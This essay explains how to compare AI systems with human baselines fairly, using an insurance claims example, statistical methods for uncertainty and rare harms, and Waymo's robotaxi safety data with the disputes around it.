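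Expert graders are expensive, so researchers are tempted to replace them with AI. OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, not far below the experts' agreement with each other. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, reused GDPval with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge. Three small judge models agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of comparisons. Their grades were fairly consistent, but all three models might be biased toward AI writing. The insurer could use an AI judge for most of the claims if its experts also graded a random sample and the two sets of grades matched for both human and AI work.

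For some tasks, the answer key is doubtful. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, moral judgment and social support. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On the social support questions, they agreed 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The official label for "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was unsupportive, but people rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average. A system that answered exactly as people do would score poorly on such a test. Ying and colleagues recommend comparing the spread of the AI's answers with the spread of people's answers.

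### Every result, and the full cost

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, lists what a report should include about a human baseline: the number of participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, what resources they had, how they scored, and how their test differed from the AI's. Under the standard, developers without a human baseline should explain why and say what they used instead. In the audit of vision benchmarks by Kang and colleagues, 47 of the 49 reports with a human baseline gave a score, so the missing information was usually about the test conditions.

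The insurer should add the handlers who dropped out, the runs that crashed and the cost of each side, including the cost of checking. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times as fast as the professionals, who needed 404 minutes per task on average. But an expert took 109 minutes to review a piece of work, and someone had to do the task again if the model's version wasn't good enough. If the model takes M minutes, the review R, the human work H, and the model wins with probability w, the expected time is

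M + R + (1 − w)H

GPT-5 won 39% of the time, so the average time comes to about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. The professional would have worked 1.12 times as fast with GPT-5's help as without it, and would have lost time with the older GPT-4o. Newer models win more often, but review time limits how much time they can save. Even a model that always won would make the professional only 3.6 times as fast, unless the reviews got shorter. The formula assumes that people's work needs no checking and that a bad result does no harm beyond the time needed to redo it.

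### Two sets of five scores

Suppose five handlers each settle one claim, the agent settles the same five claims, and blind graders score the results out of 100. The table lists each side's scores from lowest to highest.

| | Lowest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 70 |
| AI | 40 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 70 |
| AI minus people | −20 | +5 | +5 | +5 | +5 | 0 |

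Comparing the best AI score with the worst human score puts the AI 25 points ahead, while comparing the worst AI score with the best human score puts it 40 points behind. The means are equal, but they don't show the most important result, which is that the AI is slightly better at four of the five ranks and much worse at the bottom one. With more data, the insurer would compare quantiles, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of each group's scores.

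Another useful measure is the probability that a randomly chosen AI result beats a randomly chosen human one, with ties counting half. It has the same form as the AUC in peer review. Five scores on each side make 25 pairs. The AI wins 14, ties 3 and loses 8, so the probability is 15.5/25, or 0.62. This measure ignores how badly the AI loses, so it would still be 0.62 if the AI's worst score were 0 or 59 instead of 40. If a settlement needs at least 60 points to be legal, the human handlers always meet that standard and the AI fails one time in five. An insurer that looked only at the 0.62 would miss this and could make an expensive mistake.

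Neither measure depends on which claims produced which scores. Suppose each column of the table shows both sides' scores on the same claim, so the agent's 40 is paired with the handlers' 60. The paired differences are then −20, +5, +5, +5 and +5, and both sides did worst on the same claim. If the agent's scores were in the opposite order, the differences would be +25, +15, +5, −5 and −40, and the agent would have done best where people did worst. The average difference is zero in both cases, but its standard error is 5 points in the first and 11 in the second, because pairing removes the effect of difficulty only when both sides find the same claims hard.

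Five scores per side are far too few to support a conclusion. A rough 95% interval for the 0.62 runs from about 0.2 to 1. Resampling gives such intervals for any of these measures. A program draws a new set of tasks at random from those in the study, with replacement, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. It draws a new set of people in the same way, recalculates the measure from their scores on those tasks, and repeats the whole process several thousand times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

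The program has to resample both tasks and people. Suppose that ten handlers each settle the same 50 claims, with standard deviations of 8 points between handlers, 12 between claims, and 10 for everything else. The standard error of the human average is

√(8²/10 + 12²/50 + 10²/500) ≈ 3.1

An analyst who treated the 500 scores as independent would get 0.8 and publish an interval about a quarter as wide as it should be. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only ten handlers, so the insurer would gain more from recruiting more handlers than from adding claims.

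### Harms too rare for an average

Some failures are too serious to average with successes, such as sending a customer's medical records to a stranger. For these the insurer needs a rate per unit of exposure, which could be a claim, a patient or a mile. If a failure has probability r in each of n independent runs, the chance of seeing none is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If a system fails 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs is 4.9%. Three hundred runs without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1% at the usual 95% level, and for n runs the limit is about 3/n. An insurer with 100,000 claims a year could see no failures in the test and still wrongly send out 1,000 sets of records a year. If the 300 runs are 30 claims repeated ten times each, they are not independent evidence about claims in general, and the true rate could be higher still.

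### Robotaxis and human drivers

The largest comparison of this kind is in driving. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table shows how many vehicles were in crashes per million miles.

| Crashes with | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
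|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about three crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. The count could easily have been one or eight by chance, but even eight would be an 86% reduction.

Waymo's researchers match the human figures by place and road type. They use police records and mileage from the counties where the cars operate, count only passenger vehicles, and leave out freeways. Within each county, they give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because denser areas generally have more crashes. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so using a single national average would make the cars look less safe than they are in San Francisco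 and safer than they are in Phoenix.

The two sides also have to count the same thing. American drivers were in 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. A robotaxi company counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so the human figure has to count vehicles too. Dividing the number of crashes, instead of the number of crashed vehicles, by miles driven would make people look almost twice as safe as they are. Reporting differs too. Waymo must report even minor contact, but people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo corrects the human injury rate for this. Without the correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the correction.

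The company has an interest in the result, but an independent study broadly agrees. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read the reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of them to the police. By that standard, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction for injury crashes at 81%. Results by city ranged from 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Quoting only the Phoenix or Austin figure would mean choosing the best or worst case.

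Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers can't calculate crash rates for its competitors. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which shows how automated cars crash but not how often.

The size of the reported safety advantage also depends on which outcome is measured. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim that its robotaxis are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". That fits the figures for serious injuries, but human drivers' rate is 5.6 times Waymo's for injuries of any kind and about three times Waymo's for police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study.

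Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has long studied the safety of self-driving cars, says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo needs about a billion miles before anyone can judge claims about deaths. A rough calculation supports him. About 36,600 people died on American roads last year, and Americans drive some 3.2 trillion miles a year, which means one death per 87 million miles. At that rate, average drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's distance, so even a record with no deaths would only just rule out the average human rate. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles for a separate result on deaths.

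Koopman also points out that most of the miles come from places with fairly good driving conditions. The human drivers in the benchmark had the same local weather, so this doesn't undermine the comparison for Phoenix, but it limits what we can conclude about Minneapolis in January. People also crash more per mile late at night, and Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. This could bias the comparison in favour of either side, depending on when Waymo's cars drive.

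A third dispute is about which human drivers to use for comparison. Waymo's benchmark covers all local drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, because the company wants to measure its effect on current road safety. Comparing its cars only with newer human-driven cars would be a stricter test. In an insurance study that Waymo describes, its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of people's cars explains little of the gap.

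Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, a July 2026 study by a transport advocacy group and researchers at Hunter College, compares Waymo with the city's taxi, Uber and Lyft drivers. Waymo's national rate of injury crashes was about 67% lower than theirs. But its rate of crashes with a death or serious injury was 1.5 times as high, according to Gothamist.

Professional drivers are the right standard for New York's decision because robotaxis would replace them there. But the study compares Waymo's crashes in other cities with human driving in New York, so the two are not matched by place. The researchers also acknowledge discrepancies in New York's data on severe crashes. City Journal, which defends robotaxis, notes that the researchers largely concede that robotaxis have an advantage over the typical driver. The best test would compare Waymo with taxi and ride-hailing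 drivers in the cities where it already operates, but Waymo says there are no public data on those drivers' crashes and mileage.

### Whether any contest can be fair

Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, reviewed contests between people and machines in chess, Go and video games, and concluded that a completely fair one is impossible. They list seven ways in which the sides can differ:

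- what they can perceive
- how they can act, including how fast
- how much they have practised
- what recorded knowledge they can use
- how much computing power they have
- whether fear or tiredness affects them
- how much they know about the world outside the game

Removing one advantage from a comparison leaves others on both sides. DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals at the strategy game StarCraft II when it could observe the whole map at once, apart from areas hidden from both players. Its developers then made it move a camera around the map, as people have to, and it lost a live match to one of the same professionals. The program still could not get nervous, and it still had no knowledge of the world outside the game. The two sides would be equal in every respect only if the machine were practically a human being, with a human's life experience.

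The argument is convincing against the claim that winning a game proves human-level intelligence. It is much weaker against a comparison meant to inform a decision, because the decision determines which differences matter. A Waymo car has laser sensors and never drives drunk. A city considering robotaxis has no reason to remove those advantages, since its residents would benefit from them. A psychologist who wanted to know whether the car understands traffic as people do would have to remove the sensors, or at least account for them. Canaan and colleagues see value in uneven contests too. They observe that after a machine wins one, researchers usually try to win again with less human expertise, fewer practice games or slower reactions.

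### People and AI on the same side

Another objection is that pitting people against AI is the wrong test, because many people will work with AI instead of being replaced by it. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position*, call for more "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. They argue that testing AI alone pushes developers towards replacing people. Joint tests can also directly measure qualities such as helpfulness, which mean little when the AI has nobody to help.

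Testing people and AI separately does not reliably show how well they perform together. The medical chatbots, for example, named a relevant condition far more often on their own than when members of the public used them. For a company that plans to give its staff an AI assistant, the relevant test is therefore a joint one, in which people use the AI. A joint test is of little use for a driverless car. It also costs more, its result depends on how well the participants use AI, and a new model can make that result out of date before the study is finished.

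The insurer can include both kinds of test by assigning claims at random to handlers alone, the agent alone, and handlers working with the agent. The five-score example shows why the third group is needed. Suppose a handler decides, claim by claim, whether to use their own settlement or the agent's. If both sides struggled with the same claim, the team's average would range from 66 with the worst choices to 74 with the best. If the agent did best where people did worst, the range would be 61 to 79. Each side averages 70 alone, and whether the team beats that depends on how well the handlers can tell when the agent is wrong.
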